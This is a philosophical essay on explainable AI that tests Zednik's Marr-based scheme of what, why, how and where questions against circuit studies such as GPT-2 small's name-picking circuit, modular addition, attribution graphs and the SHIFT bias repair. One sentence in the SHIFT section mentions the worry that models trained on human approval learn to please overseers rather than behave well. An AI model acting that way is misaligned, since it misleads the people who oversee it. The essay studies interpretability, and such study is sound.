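Suppose that the loan network gives absurd scores to one applicant in 100,000, because of some odd interaction between its internal variables. An auditor who tries 10,000 randomly chosen applications has less than a one in ten chance of seeing the fault even once. Looking out at the environment is unlikely to help either. The bank's records may not contain a single applicant of this kind, and the absurd scores may not correspond to any regularity among borrowers. In that case there is no f′ behind them, and Zednik's why-question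 has no answer. Only an account of the intermediate steps could explain the fault. (Whether present methods would find it is a separate matter, since researchers also have to choose which inputs to study.)

Even the birthplace example can raise a how-question. The inputs Zednik names are income, date of birth and home address, but a network that never receives a birthplace could still infer it, say from the address. An auditor can compare the scores of foreign-born and native-born applicants with similar incomes without examining the network's internals, and may find a difference. The comparison would not show whether the network has formed an internal category that amounts to "born abroad" and uses it to raise the score. That is a how-question because it concerns an intermediate state. The auditor may not need the answer to enforce a rule about unequal outcomes, but might need it to enforce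 a rule against using a person's origin.

Zednik's conclusion, which mentions examiners' how-questions, therefore seems closer to the truth than the section that gives them only why-questions.

Zednik denies applicants answers to how-questions on the grounds that the provider owns the processes that handle their data. This is a weak reason, because owning something does not by itself entitle the owner to keep it secret. A company owns its account books but may still have to show them to an auditor. Zednik himself expects examiners to learn about systems they do not own.

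Zednik's own example also makes it hard to draw the line where he wants it. The learned category he likens to "foolhardy" is an intermediate state, so it belongs on the provider's side, but it is also a judgement about a particular person. Zednik accepts that people may know which personal information a system represents, and "this applicant is foolhardy" seems to be personal information. If so, the applicant has some claim to at least part of the answer to the how-question.

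Babic and colleagues note that some systems are black boxes only because their developers claim them as trade secrets. Kasirzadeh adds that simple explanations can help a company hide things. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that they would have got the credit card with another person's age and salary. This explanation is easy to follow, but it may not reveal the factors behind the decision.

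Part of Zednik's claim holds up. Most applicants have no use for a full explanation of how the network works, and neither his scheme nor Zhou and Danks's suggests that they need one. This is because of what applicants want to do, and it would be true even if nobody owned the network. Their legal entitlements are a separate matter and depend on the statute.

### Are these the right levels?

One might accept everything so far and still doubt that Marr's levels are the right way to sort questions.

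Some requests do not fit any of the four kinds of question. The data-subject who wonders what would happen if the bank deleted their record is asking about training, whereas Zednik's how-question is about the program that the trained network runs, which he distinguishes from the learning algorithm. Kasirzadeh lists several more questions about training, such as whether Nora would have fared better if the training data had included a wider range of people, or if the developers had chosen a different measure of error for the network to minimise. Kasirzadeh counts the answers as explanations of the rejection, because a different choice might have produced a different result.

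Researchers also disagree about what belongs at which level. For example, Zachary Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can work through the whole of it in their head. Sokol and Flach compare this with Marr's hardware level. Simulatability would fit the algorithmic level at least as naturally, since the person would be following the model's steps on entirely different hardware.

A third difficulty is that choosing a level does not determine how much detail to give. "These two groups of attention heads copy the next token" and a list of every connection involved could both answer a how-question. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". They add that one also has to choose how to measure precision, and that both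 choices depend on the interpreter's goals. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe may need a much more detailed account than someone who wants to steer it roughly in one direction.

*Toward A Normative Account of Machine Learning Explanation Via Levels of Abstraction*, a thesis from Utrecht University, proposes replacing Marr's levels with a method associated with the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The method starts with a list of the variables to be observed, the values they can take and what they stand for. Each such list is a level of abstraction, and there can be as many levels as there are useful lists. The thesis agrees with Zednik that opacity is relative to the person who wants the explanation. It recommends the change because Floridi's method would give people a better basis for comparing explanations.

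At the bank, the clerk's list might contain the input fields and RISK. One engineer's list might contain a few dozen learned categories, and another's might contain thousands of individual activations. A list for the data-subject could include the training records and the scores the network gives after retraining without one of them. Such lists deal with all three difficulties because they can cover training, their contents do not depend on how anyone reads Marr, and they make the amount of detail explicit.

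But the method is so flexible that it gives little advice. It requires people to state their variables but does not tell a regulator which ones to use. Marr's questions are cruder, but a regulator who knows that they are asking "why" also knows that they have to compare the system with the world outside it. People can use Marr's questions to identify what sort of thing they are looking for, and then use a list of variables to specify exactly what would count as finding it. The questions about training would need a fifth heading.

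### Can an explanation be good for nobody in particular?

The objections so far all assume that explanations are for someone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the field to which circuit studies belong, without mentioning an audience. An explanation of a neural network belongs to the field if it meets four conditions:

- It is **model-level**, meaning that it explains the network itself and not the larger product around it, which might also contain search tools, automatic prompts or several networks.
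- It is **ontic**, meaning that it refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" is not ontic, because there is no aether.
- It is **causal-mechanistic**, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" states a law. "Heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average space between them" describes a mechanism.
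- It is **falsifiable**, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

They contrast ontic explanations with epistemic ones, which help someone understand or predict a thing and may use idealisations that do not correspond to anything real.

The definition rests on the idea that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "ur-explanation" and think that researchers discover it rather than invent it. A proposed explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. This is stricter than the faithfulness that most circuit studies measure, which only requires the circuit to reproduce the network's behaviour. For example, an account of the arithmetic networks that Hupkes and colleagues studied could be based on the wrong strategy and get every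 answer right, but still be wrong about some of the intermediate totals.

This looks like a direct challenge to Zednik. If there is one ur-explanation for each network and range of inputs, it is hard to see how the right explanation could depend on who is asking.

The conflict largely disappears a few pages later, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on what the interpreter wants to do with the explanation. An account of the network's steps is true if it is faithful, but which true account is worth giving depends on the audience. Zednik can accept both claims, since he says that the different elements people cite in explaining a system are equally real but differ in how useful they are to a given person.

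Some of the remaining disagreement is only about words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that science answers "why" questions, but they follow philosophers who speak of explaining why by explaining how, and they mean explaining an output by tracing what caused it. In Zednik's terms, that answers a how-question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also attach no value judgement to "mechanistic", so a rough approximation that helps an applicant may be a good explanation that falls outside their field.

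Their claim that the entities in an explanation are real needs more support. They argue that neural networks predict new cases so well that it would be a miracle if the networks' internal representations did not correspond at least roughly to things in the world. They apply the same argument to researchers' explanations: if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions on them have the expected effects, it would be a miracle if it were not roughly right. This is fairly convincing where the match is close, as in the study of modular arithmetic they cite, but they concede that other explanations in the field match less well layer by layer. The 75 circuits for copying that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted give reason for caution, because circuits with different connections could largely stand in for one another. Reproducing the network's behaviour would not show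 which of them, if any, matched the steps of the full network.

Zednik's framework needs a separate check, independent of the audience, that an explanation is true, because an explanation can suit its recipients and still mislead them. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Zhou and Danks note that a false or distorted account is sometimes the more effective explanation, and may leave people with the wrong idea of what a system can do. An applicant might be satisfied with such an account, but Babic and colleagues warn that people become more disillusioned with a system when they later learn that an explanation of it was unfaithful.

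### Matching questions to tasks

The kind of question people ask depends on their task, and their role gives a first guess at what that task is. The guess is most reliable for developers, because a developer who wants to repair a network has to know how it works. Zhou and Danks reach the same conclusion from a different starting point. The guess is least reliable for applicants, who may be asking what to change, which regularity counted against them, or whether the bank was entitled to use it. Only the bank can answer the last question, because answering it means defending a decision rather than describing a network. Examiners fall in between, since they may need only the why-answer to check for unequal treatment but may need the how-answer to investigate a rare fault.

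This makes it harder to claim that a circuit study is useful to "regulators" or "the public". Someone who claims this has to name the task, state the question it raises, and show that the circuit answers that question correctly.

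## Which of the four questions does a circuit study answer?

We have to test Zednik's four questions on particular studies to find out which ones a circuit answers. Three well-known studies examine a small language model that picks the right name in a sentence, a tiny network that adds, and a commercial model that names a state capital. In each study, the researchers already knew the right output and wanted to find the steps that lead to it.

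### Picking the right name

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary receives the drink, so she is the indirect object, and researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs it.

Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main steps are roughly these:

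1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", and so raise its score as the next word.

Some heads don't fit this sequence. One class makes the model less likely to output the right name, and another copies that name mainly when researchers have switched off the usual name movers.

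Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they compared it with the full model and found that it kept about 87% of the difference between the scores for the two names. To test completeness, they checked whether it left out anything the model uses for the task. To test minimality, they checked whether any of its heads were unnecessary. The results supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

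This answers a how-question. "John occurs twice" is an intermediate state, and the S-inhibition heads carry out the transition from that state to the next. The researchers could tell what the model does with these sentences without studying the circuit. They built their prompts from templates, so they knew the right name for each one, and they could see from the outputs that the model usually preferred it.

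### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to do modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2, but with 113 hours instead of 12. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, describes the network as a one-layer transformer.

Here the researchers knew the right answer to all 12,769 possible sums, but not how the network computed them. It had not simply memorised its training sums, because it also solved sums it had never seen.

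They found that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps under the name "trigonometric algorithm". They are easier to follow on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees:

1. The network represents each number as an angle, A or B, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The number 5 is at 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5.
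2. It combines these values by two formulas from school trigonometry. The cosine of the total angle is cos A cos B − sin A sin B, here 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is sin A cos B + cos A sin B, here (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. An angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.
3. It gives each possible answer, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). The answer 2 gets the highest possible score, 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

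The right answer's lead over its neighbours is small, and on a clock with 113 hours it would almost vanish, because the neighbours would score more than 0.998. The network therefore does the calculation at several frequencies at once, between three and eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). On the ordinary clock, a second calculation could count each hour as 150 degrees. The answer 2 would again score 1, but its neighbours would score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else.

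Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and activations, and by ablating frequencies instead of whole components. If the account is right, removing the frequencies the network relies on should ruin its answers, and removing others should do little harm.

This explanation answers the "how" question more fully than the one for GPT-2 small, because it covers the whole task and gives the steps as formulas. It also avoids the weakness Zednik saw in feature detectors, because researchers can describe and remove a wave of a given frequency even when it is spread across many units.

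The study also helped explain grokking, in which a network like this one first does well only on the sums in its training data and then, much later, suddenly does well on new sums too. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which structures to measure, they could see the rotation procedure growing gradually before the sudden improvement and the memorised answers disappearing afterwards. Like other findings about training, this one falls outside the four questions.

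### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published two papers on a method called attribution graphs. The method traces the intermediate steps between "a specific input prompt" and the response, according to Anthropic's description, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The graph's nodes are features, such as one for Texas, instead of attention heads.

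One of the prompts given to Claude 3.5 Haiku was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". According to the summary in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the graph shows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "say a capital" to "Austin".

A graph like this is a hypothesis until somebody tests it by intervening on the model. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In a similar test on the prompt "the opposite of small is", they replaced the values for "antonym" with values for "synonym", and the model answered "little" instead of "large".

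The researchers already knew that Austin was the right answer and could see that the model gave it. They could not tell from the output whether the model had first identified Texas or had simply stored a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph answers that how-question, but only for this prompt. The model might take a different path for a question about Oakland and Sacramento, and checking would require a second graph. Comparing graphs can show that some steps are more general. Willison mentions that the same prompt in three languages produced similar circuits.

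### Who decides what the network does?

In all three studies, the researchers settled what the network was doing, at least provisionally, when they chose the task. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, think this is typical. They say that interpretability research has so far mostly confirmed existing hypotheses, while prompting (giving a model various inputs and studying its outputs) has revealed abilities that nobody knew to look for. For example, researchers had noticed that transformers copy text before anyone described the attention heads that do it. Holtzman and Tan are defending prompting against people who look down on it, so they have a reason to put the contrast strongly. But He, Achterberg and colleagues, who want interpretability research to use all of Marr's levels, also find in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) that it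 has relatively neglected the computational level.

Choosing a task does not fully answer the what-question, though. GPT-2 small's own mapping, f, covers every text it could be given, and sentences about John and Mary are a tiny part of that. Even for those sentences, the name of the task does not describe what the model does. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small gave the right name on only 79.7% of the prompts, and f includes the wrong answers too. A score that compares only "Mary" with "John" can also hide errors, because the model may rank "Mary" above "John" but some third word above both.

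Researchers may also give the task the wrong name. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) distinguish an observed behaviour from the capacity underlying it. The network in the tank story, for instance, sorted the photographs correctly without any capacity to recognise tanks.

A circuit study can help correct a mistaken description of the function a model computes. The steps in the circuit for GPT-2 small amount to finding the name that has occurred only once, which is always the indirect object in the researchers' prompts. None of them involves giving or receiving. In "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary felt ill, so John gave a drink to", Mary still gets the drink, but both names occur twice. A model that relied on these steps alone would have no clear basis for choosing "Mary". "Outputs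 the name that occurs once" may therefore describe this part of the function better than "identifies the indirect object", and researchers can test it with new prompts.

So researchers do start a circuit study with a fixed answer to the what question. For modular addition, that answer stays the same throughout the study because the researchers specified the whole mapping. With a language model, the circuit may lead them to revise their initial description of the task.

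### The world outside the network

An answer to a why-question, in Zednik's sense, must connect f with f′, the relation in the environment that f tracks. For the adding network, f′ is easy to state. It is the rule the researchers used to generate the sums that made up the network's environment.

Testing the network on new sums would be enough to discover that it tracks the rule. The circuit also explains why the network's procedure suits the task, which is closer to what Marr originally meant by "why". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the basic idea without trigonometry, saying that the network represents numbers as rotations and combines them. Rotation has the same structure as adding hours on a clock, much as ordinary addition matches the rules people accept about paying in a shop. Hours start again after the last one, and angles start again after 360 degrees.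 Adding zero corresponds to not turning, and subtracting a number corresponds to turning back.

Rotation is not the only possible procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that other researchers changed the training settings and got networks that add by qualitatively different mechanisms. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that gives its answers as images. Rotation seems to be a good procedure for the task, but not one that every network has to adopt.

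The language cases are harder because nobody designed the environment to follow a known rule. For the sentence about John and Mary, f′ would be some regularity in the text that GPT-2 small learned from. A plausible candidate is that writers seldom name the giver again as the recipient, since "John gave a drink to John" sounds odd and most people would write "himself". But this candidate comes from knowing English, and inspecting the 26 heads could not confirm it. The circuit does make the candidate more precise. Somebody could search the training text for sentences of this form and count how often the next word is the name that has occurred only once.

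The Dallas graph comes closer to answering why because its labels already refer to things in the world. Researchers can call a feature "Texas" only after comparing its activity with what the text is about. The graph also helps to distinguish two regularities the model could have learned. It could have learned that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or only that texts which mention Dallas and a capital often mention Austin too. The step through Texas and the change to Sacramento are evidence that the model tracks the geography. But Anthropic's researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the longer path, so the second regularity may contribute as well.

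Researchers can sometimes answer a why-question without examining the network's internals. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The suggested reason is that people write the number 30 more often. The researchers identified this regularity in the learning environment by comparing the model's outputs with ordinary text. This fits Zednik's view that people with why-questions should look outside the network, though studying a circuit can show them which regularity to look for.

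### Is an attention head hardware?

Several accounts based on Marr's levels place circuits at the level of implementation, although so far it has seemed natural to treat them as how-answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* lists circuits at that level in its table of methods, together with activation patching and the study of artificial neurons. The question it gives for the level is how representations and processes are "physically realized". He et al. also place circuits there, along with layers and attention heads. Holtzman and Tan use the modular addition study to show what interpretability can do at the implementation level, although they describe it as reverse-engineering an algorithm.

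This is a mistake by Zednik's definitions, because he reserves where-questions for hardware. A network's unit is a variable in a program, except on neuromorphic chips, which can have physical parts corresponding to units.

Copying GPT-2 small from one computer to another changes which chips do the arithmetic, but the name movers are still the same heads in the same layers. Everything in the circuit study therefore remains true, even if statements about which chip does what become false.

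There are still reasons for the other classification. Cognitive scientists take their methods from the study of brains, where neurons are the physical parts and there is no program that one could copy to another brain, so it is natural for them to treat artificial neurons the same way. A procedure is also distinct from the parts of the network that carry it out, as the largely interchangeable copying circuits found by Bayat Makou and colleagues illustrate. If the procedure is "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it", it makes sense to ask which heads carry it out in a given model, and people who ask this might well call it a "where" question.

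The interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared a network's parameters to a program and its architecture to a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software. This suggests a way to reconcile the two classifications. The heads implement the procedure, and the chips implement the heads. It is then correct to call the heads the procedure's "implementation", as long as nobody concludes that they are physical parts. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* is consistent with this, since it credits methods in the implementation row of its table with revealing algorithms made up of several parts.

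It is also easier to classify claims than whole studies. He and colleagues do this for a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects:

- "This model is capable of completing grammatically correct sentences" is a computational claim.
- An algorithmic claim would be that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and chooses the verb to match.
- Pointing to a set of neurons that encode the subject's number is an implementational claim.

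The study of GPT-2 small makes claims of the last two kinds. It claims that the model's procedure is to suppress the repeated name and copy the other one, and that the parts of the network that carry this out are 26 particular attention heads.

### When a study gives only a location

The choice of terms matters most when a study reports only a location. Suppose researchers announce that the bank's network handles an applicant's place of birth in layers 10 to 12. They have answered an implementation question on the cognitive scientists' classification, but not a where-question in Zednik's sense, because they have not mentioned any hardware. They have hardly answered a how-question either, because they have not identified an intermediate state, such as a category that amounts to "born abroad", or said how it affects the score. A regulator who reads that they have "located" the use of birthplace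 may think that the network's reasoning is now known, even though nobody can yet say whether birthplace raises or lowers the score.

Vilas and colleagues think many studies have this problem, treating the discovery of components that causally affect a behaviour as an explanation of that behaviour. Such a study may find the right neuron without showing what it does, or the right circuit without breaking it down into steps. They cite Wang and colleagues' study as an example of how to do better.

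Their evidence that location is not enough comes partly from language models. Other researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP blocks of a GPT model, but Hase and colleagues found that intervening there was not necessarily an effective way to edit a fact. Similarly, in neuroscience, researchers long knew which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but understood the parts much better once they had proposed a series of steps for those parts to carry out. He and colleagues also cite the worm *C. elegans*, for which a complete map of neurons and their connections was not enough to explain behaviour.

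It seems best to call layers and heads locations in the network, and to treat a report that gives only these locations as the start of an answer to the "how" question. This reserves "where" for hardware and makes clear that the rest of the "how" answer is missing. A location can still help a researcher decide which parts to examine next.

### Filling in the missing levels

Vilas and colleagues propose a framework for turning such partial findings into fuller explanations. They use four levels, following an early version of Marr's scheme that he wrote with Tomaso Poggio, and illustrate them with a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris":

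- At the computational level, researchers define the task. A fact has a subject, a relation and an attribute, here France, capital and Paris. The input leaves out the attribute, and the output supplies it. They should also say why the behaviour occurs in its environment, for example that users expect a chatbot to give true information.
- The algorithmic level gives the steps. The model might raise the scores of words associated with France, raise the scores of words associated with capitals, add the scores and choose the highest.
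- The level of primitives covers the basic operations from which the model builds those steps. One candidate is a memory in which a "key" responds to a pattern, such as a mention of France, and a matching "value" supplies associated information.
- The implementation level identifies the parts of the network that carry out these operations, such as MLP blocks or attention layers.

For example, suppose "France" adds 3 to the scores of Paris and Bordeaux, and "capital" adds 2 to those of Paris and Madrid. Paris then has the highest score, 5. The end of the Dallas graph looks rather similar, since "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise Austin's score.

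The levels are supposed to constrain one another. If researchers propose a step that the network's components could not perform, they must revise the algorithm, and if they find a component whose activity fits none of the steps, they may have missed a step. Vilas and colleagues also want researchers to ask how likely their method is to show that a proposed mechanism is absent. For instance, researchers who claim that certain MLP blocks look up facts about the subject should predict what they will find in those blocks and check that an untrained network does not produce the same result.

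This is a better guide for circuit research than simply looking for the responsible heads. It also explains why the study of GPT-2 small is hard to classify, since Vilas and colleagues count it as describing both an algorithm and its implementation. But their lowest level still consists of parts of the network, so an engineer who wants to know which chip to replace would need another level below it. Using the framework also requires someone to study the environment. The fact that users want true answers explains why factual recall is useful in a chatbot, but it does not tell an auditor which regularities the model learned from its training text.

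In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2024) arrives at a similar method from the philosophy of science. He adopts the view that explaining a behaviour means describing the parts that produce it, what each part does, and how they fit together. Researchers first break a system down into parts and operations (decomposition), then match the operations to the parts (localisation). As an optional last stage, they may rebuild the mechanism from what they have learned (recomposition).

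His best example is a study by Cammarata and colleagues of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They grouped the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families, traced the connections between them, and briefly described how simple filters combine into lines, and lines into curves. Then they set the weights of a blank network by hand to match that description. The artificial curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. This is strong evidence for a how-answer, because the researchers could not have built the copy if their description had left out an essential step. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 works in exactly the same way, since two different mechanisms may respond alike to the test images.

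A strict philosopher of mechanisms might object that a neural network is only a mathematical description, and that a real mechanism has physical parts. Rabiza accepts that an explanation based on the network is incomplete, and calls it a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits some structural details. He thinks the omission is usually harmless because the same computation can run on different physical devices. It can matter when speed is important, for example if a self-driving car has an unsuitable processor. In Zednik's terms, the sketch answers the how-question and leaves the where-question open.

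Rabiza also hopes that a mechanistic explanation can serve several kinds of stakeholder, with detailed descriptions for developers and simpler ones for users. But leaving out detail does not change which question an explanation answers. "The network combines your data into a category and then raises the score" is easier to follow than a list of neurons, but it still answers the "how" question. A loan applicant who wants to know which regularity counted against them would need additional information.

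The table compares the studies by Zednik's questions, with "where" referring only to hardware. The last row is for a study that only finds the layers involved in a behaviour.

| Study | What? | Why? | How? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, choosing a name | Researchers set the task, and the circuit suggests a more exact description of it | No, but it suggests what to look for in the training text | Yes, for one type of sentence and with gaps | No |
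| Nanda and colleagues, modular addition | Known beforehand for every input | Yes, because the rule behind the data is known and rotation matches its structure | Yes, for the whole task | No |
| Anthropic's Dallas graph | Known for one prompt | Partly, since it points to geography but also to a shortcut | Yes, for one prompt | No |
| Cammarata and colleagues' curve detectors | Detecting curves in images | Partly, since the detectors track curves, but this does not explain the network's final classification | Yes, and a rebuilt copy behaved similarly | No |
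| Location in certain layers only | Taken from the chosen task | No | Only a starting point | No |

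## Do circuit studies help developers repair and improve models?

Zednik assigns how-questions mainly to developers, so circuit studies should help developers if they help anyone. His praise for the study of generated church scenes suggests judging an answer to a how-question by whether it lets a developer alter an intermediate state and get the intended change in behaviour without damaging the model's other behaviour.

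A developer might know exactly how a fault arises and still be unable to remove it, because the network also uses the same states for something else. Developers can also change a network's behaviour without understanding it, by retraining it or rewording its instructions. A developer choosing between these approaches would want to know whether a how-answer is better than the alternatives, which Zednik doesn't consider.

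### A classifier that relied on gender

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, gives a detailed example of a repair. The work used two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. The researchers trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier could therefore get every training example right by using only gender, much as the tank network could succeed by using the weather. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

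The Pythia classifier named the right profession for 61.9% of the balanced set. In 87.4% of cases, it answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. Its accuracy was 24.4% in the group where it did worst.

To repair it, the researchers used a circuit made of features instead of attention heads. They got the features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), secondary networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

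x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength for this input. Most f values are zero for any one input. The term b is a constant, and ε is the part of the activation the autoencoder doesn't capture.

The repair method, which they call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much switching off each feature would affect the classifier's answers, and keep the features with large effects. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
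2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. Some of these promoted language associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier's final layer on the original, unbalanced data.

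The table gives the results on the balanced set as percentages. A gender score near 50 means the answers no longer follow gender.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Removing random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
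| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Removing neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Removing features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Training on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

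SHIFT passes Zednik's test here. It removed almost all of the classifiers' dependence on gender, and after retraining they did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data. Retraining did not bring the bias back, even though the data still contained only male professors and female nurses.

Removing random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. The researchers also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to find the neurons most responsible for the gender bias, removing those neurons worked much less well than removing features. The same neurons also helped to identify professions, so here the developer could find the source of the bias but not remove it without affecting that task.

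The strongest competing method was concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text using only how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of concepts. On Gemma, this method did much better than SHIFT without retraining, but SHIFT overtook it after retraining, the fourth step.

A developer who could collect biographies of male nurses and female professors would not need SHIFT, since the method in the last row of the table works just as well. SHIFT is more useful where such data are unavailable. Marks and colleagues worry about advanced language models trained on human approval. If pleasing the overseer and behaving well always earn the same reward, the training data contain no labelled example that distinguishes the two.

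People can use SHIFT without knowing in advance which unwanted signal the classifier has learned, but someone still has to recognise it as unwanted. They can't tell from a list of features alone whether a nurse's gender is relevant to the task, because that depends on what the classifier is for. Marks and colleagues accept that different people may label the same feature differently.

### How much of the repair came from the circuit?

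The researchers chose features by their effect on the classifier and then switched some of them off, which didn't require knowing how the features were connected. The experiment is therefore good evidence that finding readable features that affect an output is useful, but weaker evidence that tracing how they work together is useful.

Connections and pathways could matter more in other repairs. Marks and colleagues also built an automatic system that found thousands of behaviours in Pythia and a circuit for each. The circuit for one behaviour that looked like a single skill, continuing a numbered sequence, contained both general features for "what comes next" and narrow ones that recognised patterns such as "A3 … A" and helped to predict 4. If a developer tried to stop this behaviour by disabling only the general features, the narrow ones might keep it going.

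A circuit also has to be small enough for someone to read. In a separate study of how the models make verbs agree with their subjects, Marks and colleagues kept the circuits small so that they could label the parts by hand. The Pythia circuit for one type of sentence had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance. Larger circuits did much better. On average across the tasks, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, while explaining even half of it with neurons took around 1,500 neurons.

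Some nodes in these circuits are error terms, the parts of an activation that the autoencoder did not capture. Researchers can measure their effects but cannot interpret them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied the method to another Bias in Bios classifier built on Pythia-70M, once with a general autoencoder and once with a specialised one. Its circuit diagrams still had to allow for error terms. A developer may therefore trace part of a fault to error terms and be unable to explain it further.

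### Would a simpler method do?

Soon after SHIFT, other researchers began comparing SAEs with ordinary ways of controlling a model, with disappointing results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. For example, a method might have to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge while answering an unrelated request. The tests used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B.

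A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1), or 1.5, and one that ignores the concept gets 0 whatever its other scores.

Telling the model to include the concept worked best, averaging 0.894. Three kinds of fine-tuning, or further training, scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and SAE features scored 0.165. A method Wu and colleagues introduced, which learns one direction from labelled examples, scored 0.543. Changing internal activations therefore has some promise, but it worked better when researchers started from the concept they wanted than when they looked for it among the features an SAE had found.

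They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, scored 0.940, while SAE features scored 0.695. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. But the directions the probes learned were almost useless for steering, with a score of 0.098. This resembles Zednik's complaint that diagnostic classifiers do not show how to change a network.

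Using labelled examples to choose sparse autoencoder (SAE) features raised their detection score to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A feature that detects a concept very well can therefore still be a poor way to control it.

AxBench gives some evidence against Zednik's expectation that changes to intermediate states will have wider and more systematic effects than changes to the input. Changing the input worked better in these tests, partly because chatbots learn to follow instructions during training. The bank's loan network takes no instructions, so its developer could not tell it to ignore birthplace. But the developer could retrain it, and fine-tuning also worked much better than the SAE features in AxBench.

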